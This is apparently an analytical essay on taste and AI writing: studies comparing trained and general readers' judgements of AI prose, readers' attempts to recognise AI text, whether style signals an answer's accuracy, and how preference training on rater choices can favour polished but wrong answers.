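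Even if taste is valuable, models may come to supply it instead of people. Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, compares taste to "prompt engineering", which journalists had recently called the profession of the future but which mattered less once models needed less careful instructions. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, since their makers train them on literary criticism and on people's ratings of answers. In the table, the weaker human chooser would add nothing to a model that could choose with a correlation of 0.8. The relevant evidence comes from tests of models' own taste. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, was still asking in late November whether taste is the last thing protecting people from replacement.

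In *Why tech bros are obsessed with “taste”*, a newsletter post about his New Yorker column, Kyle Chayka distrusts all the talk about taste and calls it "taste-washing". He argues that AI companies associate themselves with taste because most people find their tools threatening and not at all cool. Wang named Anthropic as an example of good taste, but *Taste is a new core skill* (didoriot, 2026) reports that The New Yorker gave a pop-up where Anthropic sold stylish caps as an example of taste-washing.

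Companies' internal marketing plans would be good evidence about their motives. But Chayka's charge doesn't show that taste is becoming less valuable, because a company can be right about an idea it promotes for selfish reasons. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* takes the criticism further, in a way close to Bourdieu's, by arguing that talk of taste justifies executives' authority. One test would be to compare employees from different social classes whose choices match an expert panel's equally well. If firms credited only those from privileged families with taste, that would support the criticism.

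Chayka also discusses a New York Times poll in which nearly half of readers preferred AI passages to passages from well-known literature. He suggests that the online world may have damaged people's ability to exercise taste. The overall figure can't show whether this is true, or even whether readers shared a standard. If readers split evenly on every pair, two random readers would agree half the time, for a kappa of 0. If 90% preferred the AI passage in half of the pairs and 10% did in the rest, the overall figure would still be 50%, but two random readers would agree 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64. To test Chayka's explanation, researchers would have to compare similar readers with more and less exposure to algorithmic feeds, preferably after assigning the exposure at random.

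In his essay *Against Taste*, which The Star and didoriot quote, the investor Will Manidis calls the emphasis on taste a "fundamental demotion" of human agency, because it puts people at the end of the process, evaluating what a machine has already made. This is partly a claim about what makes work worthwhile, which no experiment could settle, but how people use AI is also relevant. A writer who starts with an idea and rewrites the model's drafts still helps make the work, unlike one who only picks a favourite draft.

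It also matters whether people can keep good taste without making things. Hume thought that frequent, careful looking was enough to train a judge. Dustycloud's *But where does taste come from?* suggests that using generative AI may weaken taste, and recommends using it sparingly. The evidence so far is thin. Huang and Poon (2026), in *SuperSkillsStack*, analysed reflections by 80 teams of design students and found taste in every one. But they counted any evaluation or refinement of AI output as taste, and the course had asked students to describe where AI had failed and what they did about it, so almost any answer would have qualified. A stronger study would randomly assign students to spend a term either writing their own drafts or only choosing among a model's. It would then compare how well each group's judgements of unfamiliar work matched those of several independent panels.

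## How trained writers and general readers judge AI prose

Early comparisons of AI and human writing gave conflicting results. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people rated AI-generated poems more favourably than poems by human authors. In another experiment published that year, literary experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker* and almost always preferred the magazine's. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists six such studies. AI came out ahead in two, both judged by ordinary readers, and behind in two, both judged by literary experts. In the other two, AI and human writing were roughly level. But the studies also used different models, texts and human writers, so comparing them can't show that expertise made the difference. Testing that requires both kinds of reader to judge the same texts.

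### Two groups of readers, one set of excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment comparing how trained writers and general readers judge AI prose. The trained group was 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for an MFA, the American graduate degree in creative writing. The general readers were 516 university-educated people recruited online.

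The trained readers first wrote the human half of the material. They chose whom to imitate from a list of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author they received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage, then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions.

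The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen material). They bought the books of 30 living authors from the list, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's words, leaving out the passages that the writers had imitated. Each copy produced one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human versions.

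Readers saw two excerpts, one written by a human and one by an AI, in random order and without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The trained readers never judged their own work.

| Task and AI method | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | Choices that went to AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting alone | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
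| Quality, prompting alone | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style, prompting alone | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Style, prompting alone | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Style, fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

These odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. When readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, the odds are 0.58/0.42 = 1.38 for the AI excerpt and 0.42/0.58 = 0.72 for the human one, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. The odds ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' early preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold,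 but these readers chose human excerpts only about 2.7 times as often as prompted AI ones.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was far higher among the trained readers. Given how often each group chose AI, two trained readers would have agreed on quality in about 77% of the prompted pairs, and two general readers in about 55%. The general readers leaned towards AI as a group, but one reader's choice was a poor predictor of another's.

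Some of that disagreement may reflect haste rather than differences in taste. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need over two minutes to read two 300-word excerpts properly. They also paid the trained readers $7.50 for each quality comparison and the general readers about $15 an hour. The comparison between the groups would be fairer if general readers received the same pay and had to meet a higher minimum time.

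The trained readers agreed even more about the quality of the fine-tuned pairs, at about 84%, although their choices split fairly evenly between human and AI. They must have clearly preferred the AI excerpt in some pairs and the human one in others. Their agreement also makes their overall preference for fine-tuned AI less certain, because three readers who usually agree provide less evidence than three independent ones. A rough allowance for this puts the AI's share at 58% plus or minus 9 points, which just includes an even split. The trained readers' preference on style and both of the general readers' preferences were large enough to remain clear after the same correction. The 90 pairs also contained only 30 different AI excerpts, which adds further uncertainty.

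### Older and newer models

The trained readers' dislike of prompted AI also varied by model. When judging quality, they chose GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 19% of the time each, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% of the time (confidence interval 33% to 54%). Claude may therefore have come close to matching the writers without fine-tuning. General readers chose GPT-4o 62% of the time, Claude 60% and Gemini 50%.

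All three models are now old, and their successors may have different habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. Chayka probably discussed the same quiz, and the share may have changed since Chayka put it at nearly half. The quiz is some evidence that general readers still like AI prose, but its participants chose to take part, and the figure doesn't separate trained readers from the rest.

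### Whether the gap closed

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reported a much smaller gap between experts' and lay readers' preferences after fine-tuning. It used the same 28 writers and 131 lay readers, and counted the majority verdict on each pair of human and AI excerpts. With prompting alone, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant.

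The larger experiment, however, suggests that fine-tuning more than halved the gap on quality but did not remove it. Counting individual choices, the gap fell from about 30 points to 12, and the remaining difference was highly significant. Majority voting explains part of the contrast with the companion paper, because it magnifies a shared leaning. The experts' preference for human writing was 73% among individual choices but 83% among majority verdicts. The companion paper also had only 90 verdicts from each group on the fine-tuned excerpts. Its 6.7-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so it is consistent with a gap of 12.

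Readers agreed on 84% of the pairs, so they could tell the excerpts apart in quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning made AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers, which may be true of whether a person or an AI wrote it, but not of its quality.

The writers took the result badly. Before interviewing 21 of them, the researchers sent each one 15 pairs to review. In ten, a reader had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred AI to another person's work. Many came to doubt their judgement, and one admitted to looking "primarily for just readability". Seeing only pairs that AI had won would shake most people's confidence. But they had been asked to choose the better excerpt, not to identify the human one, and their agreement with each other suggests that they did so consistently.

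### What trained readers notice

Both groups had to explain their choices. General readers often wrote that an excerpt flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences are famously long. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted the phrases they were discussing. They also tended to pick out the same phrases as one another. Two trained readers objected to an imitation of Annie Ernaux in which the narrator, eating in an expensive restaurant, explains at length that she feels working-class. Both preferred a version in which she remarks, "I didn't know what yogurt was," while watching another girl eat.

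A short invented passage shows three of the faults that a trained reader might mark:

> Ruth opened the drawer with trembling hands. She saw her father's watch, his glasses and his pen. A wave of grief washed over her. She realised how much she had always loved him. The watch had stopped, but her love had not.

| Part of the passage | Objection |
|---|---|
| "with trembling hands"; "A wave of grief washed over her" | Cliché: readers have met these phrases so often that they no longer picture a hand or a wave. |
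| "She realised how much she had always loved him" | Needless explanation: her reaction to the drawer has already made this clear. |
| "The watch had stopped, but her love had not" | Needless explanation again, as a neat contrast that tells the reader what the watch means. |
| All five sentences | Predictable rhythm: each has seven to ten words and starts with its subject. |

A writer who wanted to avoid these faults might try this instead:

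> Her father's watch had stopped. Ruth wound it, set it by the oven clock and wore it to work, though it was too big for her and she had to keep pushing it back up her arm.

This version never mentions grief, so readers have to infer it from what Ruth does. Some general readers would probably still prefer the first version, which is easier to follow and leaves no doubt about what Ruth feels.

Cliché is the easiest of these faults to measure. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model list the clichés in each excerpt, kept the phrases that two of the researchers separately accepted, and calculated what share of the excerpt's words those phrases made up. In the first passage about Ruth, 10 of the 42 words belong to clichés, a density of 24%. The real excerpts contain similar phrases. When the three models imitated a Han Kang scene in which a woman gives birth alone, all three gave the woman "trembling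 hands". One of the human writers gave her "shaking hands", so a stock phrase doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text.

Clichés explain only a small part of the trained readers' dislike of AI prose. The researchers scored each excerpt with Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. When the AI excerpts came from prompting alone, trained readers were much less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram scored as AI, while the score made little difference to general readers' choices. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices, and three measured features together accounted for 25.4%. The features the researchers describe also include variation in sentence length and the mix of parts of speech. They don't include needless explanation, which trained readers complained about repeatedly and which could account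 for some of the remainder.

After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for a statistically insignificant 1.3% of the link. This result is less informative than it seems, because Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97% before fine-tuning, which left little for cliché density to explain.

### Two clusters of readers

Marco and colleagues tried to infer what readers value solely from which stories they preferred. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had preferred. They then grouped the readers by which features the predictions relied on most, without using information about who was an expert.

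The readers fell into two clusters. The first was mainly lay readers, whose choices depended most on sentence complexity, range of vocabulary and ease of reading. They seemed to like elaborate prose as long as it stayed accessible. The second was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the variety of themes and rhetorical devices, changes in sentence length and the handling of emotion. Creative writing students were divided between the two.

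The researchers conclude that AI does well with a group of readers when its texts have the features that group values. This would explain why earlier studies seemed to conflict. The table shows how often readers preferred AI texts in four of the datasets.

| Readers | Human texts | AI | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
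| Creative writing students | Five comic stories | 12 models | 23.0% |
| Literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Writers, teachers and literary agents | *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The preference for AI writing falls as readers become more expert, but the human writing it is compared with also gets better, so business students might have preferred *The New Yorker* too. Ordinary readers don't always favour AI. In the fifth dataset, they gave human stories higher scores than AI stories on every criterion, probably because the best of the AI systems was GPT-2, a much older and weaker model.

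The clusters may also partly reflect how the human and AI texts differed in each dataset, rather than what each reader valued. GPT-4's synopses were far more cheerful than Pron's, scoring 0.78 for positive sentiment against 0.05, so an expert who preferred Pron for his ideas would appear in the program's results to care about sentiment. The experiment with MFA writers is stronger evidence that training matters, because both groups judged the same excerpts. The reasons its readers gave also broadly fit the two clusters.

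The measurements of rhythm are less clear. Sentence length varied more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's (a standard deviation of 24 words against 17), but more in GPT-4's stories than in those from *The New Yorker* (15 words against 11). In both comparisons, the texts with longer average sentences also varied more, and dividing by the average length removes most of the difference. Trained readers may be responding to where the long and short sentences fall, which a standard deviation doesn't measure.

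### Why fine-tuning changed the verdict

If trained readers objected mainly to surface habits, removing those habits should have won them over, and the results for GPT-4o support this. After fine-tuning, its share of the trained readers' choices on quality rose from 19% to 58%, and Pangram recognised almost none of its excerpts as AI-written. Some trained readers may have marked an excerpt down simply because they guessed that a model wrote it. One writer said in the interviews that "you want to always be picking the person".

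In one set of excerpts, three trained readers compared the same human passage with two AI versions. The passage comes from a story by Tony Tulathimutte, in which a man emails everyone he knows to say he is gay and finds that nobody minds much. Prompted GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and ended by explaining the anticlimax, and all three readers preferred the human version. The fine-tuned model described the friendly replies as "a turbocharged Like button", and all three preferred the AI version.

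But these readers also praised what the fine-tuned version had gained, especially a distinctive voice and a sense of the man's life online. General readers' choices also suggest a gain. They had hardly minded the earlier faults, yet GPT-4o's share of their choices on quality rose from 62% to 70% after fine-tuning, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant change with fewer lay readers. So fine-tuning probably both removed faults and added strengths learned from the author's books.

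The fine-tuned model also had help that the writers lacked. It had trained on the author's complete works, while the writers received 20 excerpts. The researchers then used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in its output, whereas the human version of the Tulathimutte passage still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing". The writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be what they do best. The result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI to Tulathimutte, or to the same writers working in their own styles.

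An editor could test how much the surface habits matter by removing only the clichés and needless explanations from GPT-4o's prompted excerpts. If trained readers then chose the edited excerpts nearly 58% of the time, the habits would explain most of the reversal. If the share stayed near 19%, the voice the model learned from the books must have mattered more.

Short excerpts may also hide the faults that matter most in long work. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of seriously contradicting itself in each 450-word passage. A reader of a single excerpt would see a contradiction only one time in 50. A 90,000-word novel contains 200 such passages, so it would have four contradictions on average, and only about a 2% chance of having none.

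The experiment also couldn't show whether the fine-tuned models repeat themselves from scene to scene, because each wrote only one excerpt. If one of them ended every scene with the same kind of joke, readers would have had no way to notice. Over a whole book, the patterns it learned in fine-tuning might become as tiresome as its old ones.

The excerpts also required little invention, since the instructions specified the characters and events. Experts who judged Pron's synopses against GPT-4's cared about originality, and GPT-4 did significantly better when it worked from Pron's titles than from its own. Those synopses were only about 600 words long, so weak ideas can show even in short work when the model has to come up with them. In the *New Yorker* comparison, the models had to build whole stories from one-sentence plots and lost almost every time. But they were older models without fine-tuning,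 and they were competing against published authors, so the result can't show how much the length or the need for invention mattered.

The two explanations are compatible. Surface habits and a borrowed voice can explain the reversal on these excerpts, while the limits of short excerpts affect what the reversal implies about books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that their results support no conclusions about long texts. In a better test, fine-tuned models and human writers would each write complete stories from a one-line idea. Some trained readers would judge the whole stories, and others would judge random 450-word excerpts from them. If readers preferred the AI's excerpts but the humans' complete stories, the short excerpts would have hidden the AI's faults. If they preferred the AI's work in both cases, trained readers would have much less reason to expect human writers to regain their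 advantage in longer works.

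## Whether good or bad style is a reason to trust an answer

When an answer seems careless or machine-like, many skilled readers infer that little thought went into it and that its claims are therefore less likely to be true. This is reasonable with human writers, since someone who didn't reread their sentences may not have rechecked their figures either.

Suppose someone in a mountain hut asks two chatbots how long to boil pasta, and gets these replies:

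Water boils at a lower temperature up here, so your pasta will need longer to cook.

> Water boils sooner up a mountain, so take the pasta out a minute early.

An editor would cut most of the first answer and leave the second alone, but only the first is right. Water boils sooner at altitude because it boils at a lower temperature, and pasta cooks more slowly at that temperature. But one example doesn't show that judging correctness by style is useless, since it only has to work more often than chance to be useful.

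### How much a clumsy answer reveals

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones are clumsily written. In 100 answers, 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 32 of the 80 right ones would be clumsy. So 12 of the 44 clumsy answers, or 27%, would be wrong. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

| Clumsy style appears in | Clumsy answers that are wrong | Well-written answers that are wrong |
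|---|---|---|
| 60% of wrong answers, 40% of right ones | 27% | 14% |
| 50% of both | 20% | 20% |
| 40% of wrong answers, 60% of right ones | 14% | 27% |

In the second row, style is no reason to trust or distrust an answer. In the third row, a reader who distrusts clumsy answers does worse than one who ignores style.

Even the modest difference in the first row can help a reader decide what to check. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a reliable check costs $20, checking all 100 answers costs $2,000, and checking none also costs $2,000 in errors. Checking only the 44 clumsy answers costs $880, plus $800 for the eight errors among the rest, or $1,680 in total. Rejecting the clumsy answers unchecked is much cruder, because it discards 32 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. Style alone would separate right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 2.1 for the hypothetical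 expert from earlier.

No one seems to have published these percentages for current models. Researchers could measure them by asking editors to score the style of several thousand answers without knowing which were right. The closest evidence is the old experiment with patients' questions, in which the public found GPT-3's less accurate answers almost as easy to understand as its more accurate ones. That gives little reason to expect a strong link between style and accuracy, but ease of understanding is not the same as good style.

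Style could also help a reader tell a weak model from a strong one without helping them tell either model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a weaker model gives wrong answers 40% of the time and clumsy ones 80% of the time, while a stronger model's rates are 10% and 20%. Within each model, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be clumsy. The table shows how many answers would be wrong if each model gave 100.

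| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy answers | 32 of 80 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Well-written answers | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Someone reading a mixture of answers from unknown sources would be right to prefer the well-written ones, but would learn nothing from style if they used only the stronger model. A reader might therefore learn to distrust clumsy prose on the open web, where doing so is useful, and then wrongly apply the habit to a single chatbot.

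### Whether clumsy prose means less thought

A model's habits of style come largely from its training, so a model that calls everything a game changer will do so whether or not it has good grounds for the claim that follows. A user can ask for plainer prose, but the request doesn't check any facts. Fine-tuning on famous authors' books made GPT-4o's prose far more popular with trained readers, but nothing in that training would have made the model more reliable about toxicology.

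Judging by style makes more sense when the judgement is about the person who passed the text on. If a colleague's report reads like a chatbot's work, a reader may reasonably wonder whether the colleague checked it, as some lawyers failed to check their citations. But the colleague may have spent a week on the research and used a model only to write it up, perhaps because they were working in a second language. The reader would learn more by asking how the colleague arrived at an important figure than by studying the report's wording.

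Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that a machine wrote the reply, so noticing that it sounds machine-written doesn't help them judge whether it is right.

### How well readers recognise AI text

When readers don't know who wrote a text, the inference depends on recognising AI writing. People who often use ChatGPT for writing can do this very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked such users to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article.

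Most other groups do much worse. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

Very short texts can be even harder to identify as human or AI. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) tested 144 students at Japanese universities on haiku, traditional poems with a pattern of 5, 7 and 5 short sound units. Each student read six prize-winning human haiku and six by one of six models. Students classified 49% of the poems correctly when the model was GPT-5, 50% when it was Gemini 2.5 and 52% when it was StableLM-7B, all close to guessing. The other three models, which were small or old, were easier to recognise, at 59% to 67%.

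Each of these figures comes from 288 judgements, so its margin of error is about six percentage points, and somewhat more because the same students judged several haiku. The students could therefore have been slightly able to recognise GPT-5's work. One of its winter haiku reads, in English, "Frost columns, in the footprints of zori, morning light" (zori are sandals). A text this short has little room for the repeated phrases and neat contrasts that reveal AI authorship in longer texts.

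Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published a study of prose fiction in August 2026. In two of its experiments, 905 people each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

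With several hundred people guessing, 40% correct is too low to be bad luck. Participants could apparently tell the stories apart to some extent but tended to attribute each to the wrong author. They may have assumed that the story they preferred was the human one. If 60% preferred the AI story and everyone guessed this way, 40% would be right.

Skill with AI seems to matter more than literary knowledge for recognizing AI writing. In the abstract of an earlier version of the Villanova paper, *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg report that people who rated their expertise with AI more highly made more correct guesses, while expertise in literature made no such difference. Both were self-ratings, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of professional writers with other readers. But it fits the success of the frequent users, who had seen enough AI prose to learn its patterns.

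Readers without this experience often agree on the wrong clues. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an earlier study in which people took correct grammar, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Now some readers treat polish as a sign of AI. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, a description of a dataset on recognising AI text, warns that polish, repetition and formulaic structure may seem to give AI away, but human writing can contain all three. A model can also avoid them if the user asks.

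Better imitation will probably make the remaining clues less useful. The fine-tuned imitations of famous authors already got past a detection program almost every time. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looked for clues beyond style, such as how much the characters shape events and whether the story is told in chronological order. Clues like these would be hard to find in a two-paragraph answer about blood pressure.

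Even where AI text is less reliable, readers who sometimes misidentify it have less reason to distrust a report because it seems AI-written. Suppose half of a reader's reports come from AI, and that 30% of those and 10% of the human ones contain a serious error. If the reader were right about who wrote a report only 60% of the time, the reports they judged to be AI would have an error rate of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, and the others 18%, a difference hardly worth acting on. Wrong guesses can also harm people. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after accusations of using AI.

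### Why people take what they like for human work

The haiku study supports the idea that people credit good work to humans. When students liked a haiku more, the odds that they called it human were 1.72 times as high, but the odds that they were right about its author fell slightly, to 0.83 times what they were. Given a random pair of haiku, one called human and one not, a statistical model using the students' ratings of qualities such as fluency and coherence could pick out the one called human about 79% of the time. The model did no better than guessing at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

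A much larger dataset shows the same pattern for pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Readers judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. The 9,152 people in the main analysis called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjustment for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human".

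People called 87% of their human-made favourites human, while everyone else called 65% of the same pictures human. For AI-made favourites, the figures were 68% and 46%. The difference between the two groups was almost the same for human pictures (22.4 points) and AI ones (21.8 points). If people had simply recognised and admired good human art, it should have appeared only for human pictures. The gap between human and AI pictures was also 19 points in both groups. In signal detection terms, liking a picture mostly lowered the threshold for calling it human.

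Knowing about art helped people recognise AI pictures but didn't remove their bias towards calling their favourite pictures human. The 379 people who considered themselves experts in human art were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for people who knew almost nothing about it. Yet these self-described experts were also 22.8 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite.

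Disliking AI art didn't remove the bias either. The people with the lowest opinion of AI art were the most accurate group, at 63.9%, but 47% of them chose an AI picture as their favourite. Of those who did, 80% believed a person had made it. Some people may keep disliking AI art partly because they credit the examples they enjoy to human artists.

These figures can't show whether people decided a human had made a picture because they liked it, or liked it more because they thought a human had made it. Participants named their favourite only after judging all 50 pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which 230 people rated ten poems and judged whether a human had written each one after rating it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale raised the chance of a "human" verdict by 11.5 percentage points. This order doesn't settle the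 question, because people may still have formed a suspicion about the author while reading.

In that experiment, liking a poem was a misleading sign that a human had written it. Participants rated the AI poems at 5.30 on average and the human ones at 4.18, and identified the source correctly only 47.3% of the time. The human poets included Chaucer and T. S. Eliot, who are harder to read than ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. Ease of reading may have raised the AI poems' ratings, and people also take it as a sign of truth.

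Some participants in a related experiment by Porter and Machery explained their verdicts in similar terms. They had called the poem human 90% of the time when they mentioned merits such as beauty, soul or meaning, but only 7% of the time when they used words like "generic" or "soulless". Few explanations used either kind of word, but in those that did, participants came close to stating the inference that skilled readers make about answers.

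Polished writing could therefore indirectly raise trust in a false answer. A reader who enjoys an anonymous web page may decide that a thoughtful person wrote it, and then trust its claims as much as they would trust that person. The experiments with poems and pictures support only the first step. They didn't test whether people believed factual claims more after deciding that a human had made them.

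### What an authorship label changes

Researchers can test the effect of believing in a human author by giving different people the same text with different labels. In the largest of the Villanova experiments, 1,682 people each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and were told, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written a story raised its rating by about 3%. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings.

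Three stories of each kind are too few to show that ChatGPT writes better fiction than people, since a different choice of human stories might have reversed the result. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger because it comes from comparing ratings of the same stories. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, readers consistently rated poems and stories lower when researchers said AI had written them, whether the characters were people, animals or robots.

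In the Villanova experiment, the text made more difference than the label, and the same was true of the poems. Telling people that a named poet rather than an AI program had written a poem raised its rating by 0.81 points out of 7. People who received no label rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human poems. The label may also have had an unusually large effect on the poems' ratings, because some of the credit could have gone to the poet's name.

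An authorship label can change how people read a text as well as how they score it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites research in which people read identical metaphors attributed either to a famous 20th-century poet or to a computer program. They found the metaphors more meaningful and interpreted them more richly when the poet was named as the author. A reader who expects thought behind a sentence may make more effort to find it. This makes it harder to judge an answer by its style, since a reader who already suspects AI wrote it may find it thoughtless partly because of that suspicion.

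People who rate AI stories lower may still defer to an AI's judgement, even when it is wrong. Flattery swayed people just as much when they thought it came from an AI, and the Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh grade when it had an AI label.

### When distaste protects a reader

Distaste for an answer's style is most useful when a fault in the prose is also a fault in the content. An answer that would suit almost anyone may not account for the facts of the reader's own case. The AI Overview that wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods gave advice that suits many other people. An editor who dislikes generic prose might ask what in the advice was specific to pancreatic cancer, which could help them find the error. Vague wording deserves similar suspicion, so a reader told that stress "can play a role" in an illness can ask how large a role and for whom.

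Distaste for clumsy writing can also protect experts by making them check. The 100 answers in the first row of the table on style contain 20 errors, and 44 of the answers are clumsy. An expert who has time to check only 44 answers, and who catches 80% of the errors in those, would catch about 10 errors by choosing the clumsy answers and about 7 by choosing at random. If style were unrelated to accuracy, both methods would work equally well. The danger is that the expert will treat the 56 well-written answers as checked, although they contain eight errors.

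Readers are most likely to reject sound content when they object to a habit that runs through all of a model's answers. If a model calls everything a game changer, a reader who rejects every answer containing that phrase will reject all its correct answers too. Readers also reject sound content when they dismiss a correct proof because it is tedious, or a careful report because its author used a model to tidy the English. Experts have the least excuse, because they can judge the claims directly.

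Researchers could measure how much judging by style harms experts' accuracy by giving them the same right and wrong claims in good and bad prose. If bad prose made experts reject more wrong claims but no more right ones, their distaste would be making them read more carefully. If they rejected more of both, they would mostly be rejecting claims because of the style.

A reader can try something similar by reducing an answer to its claims before judging it. The first pasta answer becomes "water boils at a lower temperature up here, so cook it for longer", and the second becomes "water boils sooner up here, so cook it for less time". The two now read equally well, and only someone who knows that pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water can choose between them.

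## How the choice of judges shapes the models

Suppose a company showed the two pasta answers to thousands of people and trained a chatbot to write the kind of answer they preferred. People who knew how altitude affects cooking would choose the right answer, and many of the others would choose the better written one. The chatbot's answers would then depend on how many people from each group the company had asked.

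Companies train language models on people's choices between answers and use people's judgements to decide which version of a model to release. Some companies now use other language models as judges because they are faster and cheaper than people.

### How preference training works

In preference training, which comes after a language model has learned to produce text, raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The company uses many of these choices to train a reward model, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is a second program that gives any answer a numerical score. It stands in for the raters, who couldn't read every answer the language model writes during training.

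If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores rA and rB, it predicts how often raters will choose A with this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. For an answer with a one-point lead, the chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

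Suppose raters compare answer A, which is correct but plainly written, with answer B, which is polished but wrong. Raters who spot the error choose A, while the rest judge by the writing and choose B 70% of the time. If 20% of raters spot the error, raters choose A in 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 44% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices then scores B higher, and the language model learns to write more answers like B. If 80% spot the error, raters choose A in 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 86% of comparisons, and training discourages the error. Raters choose the two answers equally often when about 29% of them spot the error.

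The last step can turn a narrow preference into a strong habit. Companies usually penalise the language model for moving too far from the way it wrote before, because otherwise it may find strange text that happens to score well. In the standard mathematical treatment, ideal training multiplies the odds that the model writes B instead of A by

exp((rB − rA) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a model that was equally likely to write either answer ends up writing them in the same proportions as the raters chose them. A weaker penalty exaggerates the raters' preference. The table uses a β of 0.1 and considers only these two answers.

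| Raters who spot the error | A wins | rA − rB | How often the trained model writes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 92% |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 4% |
| 80% | 86% | 1.82 | Almost never |

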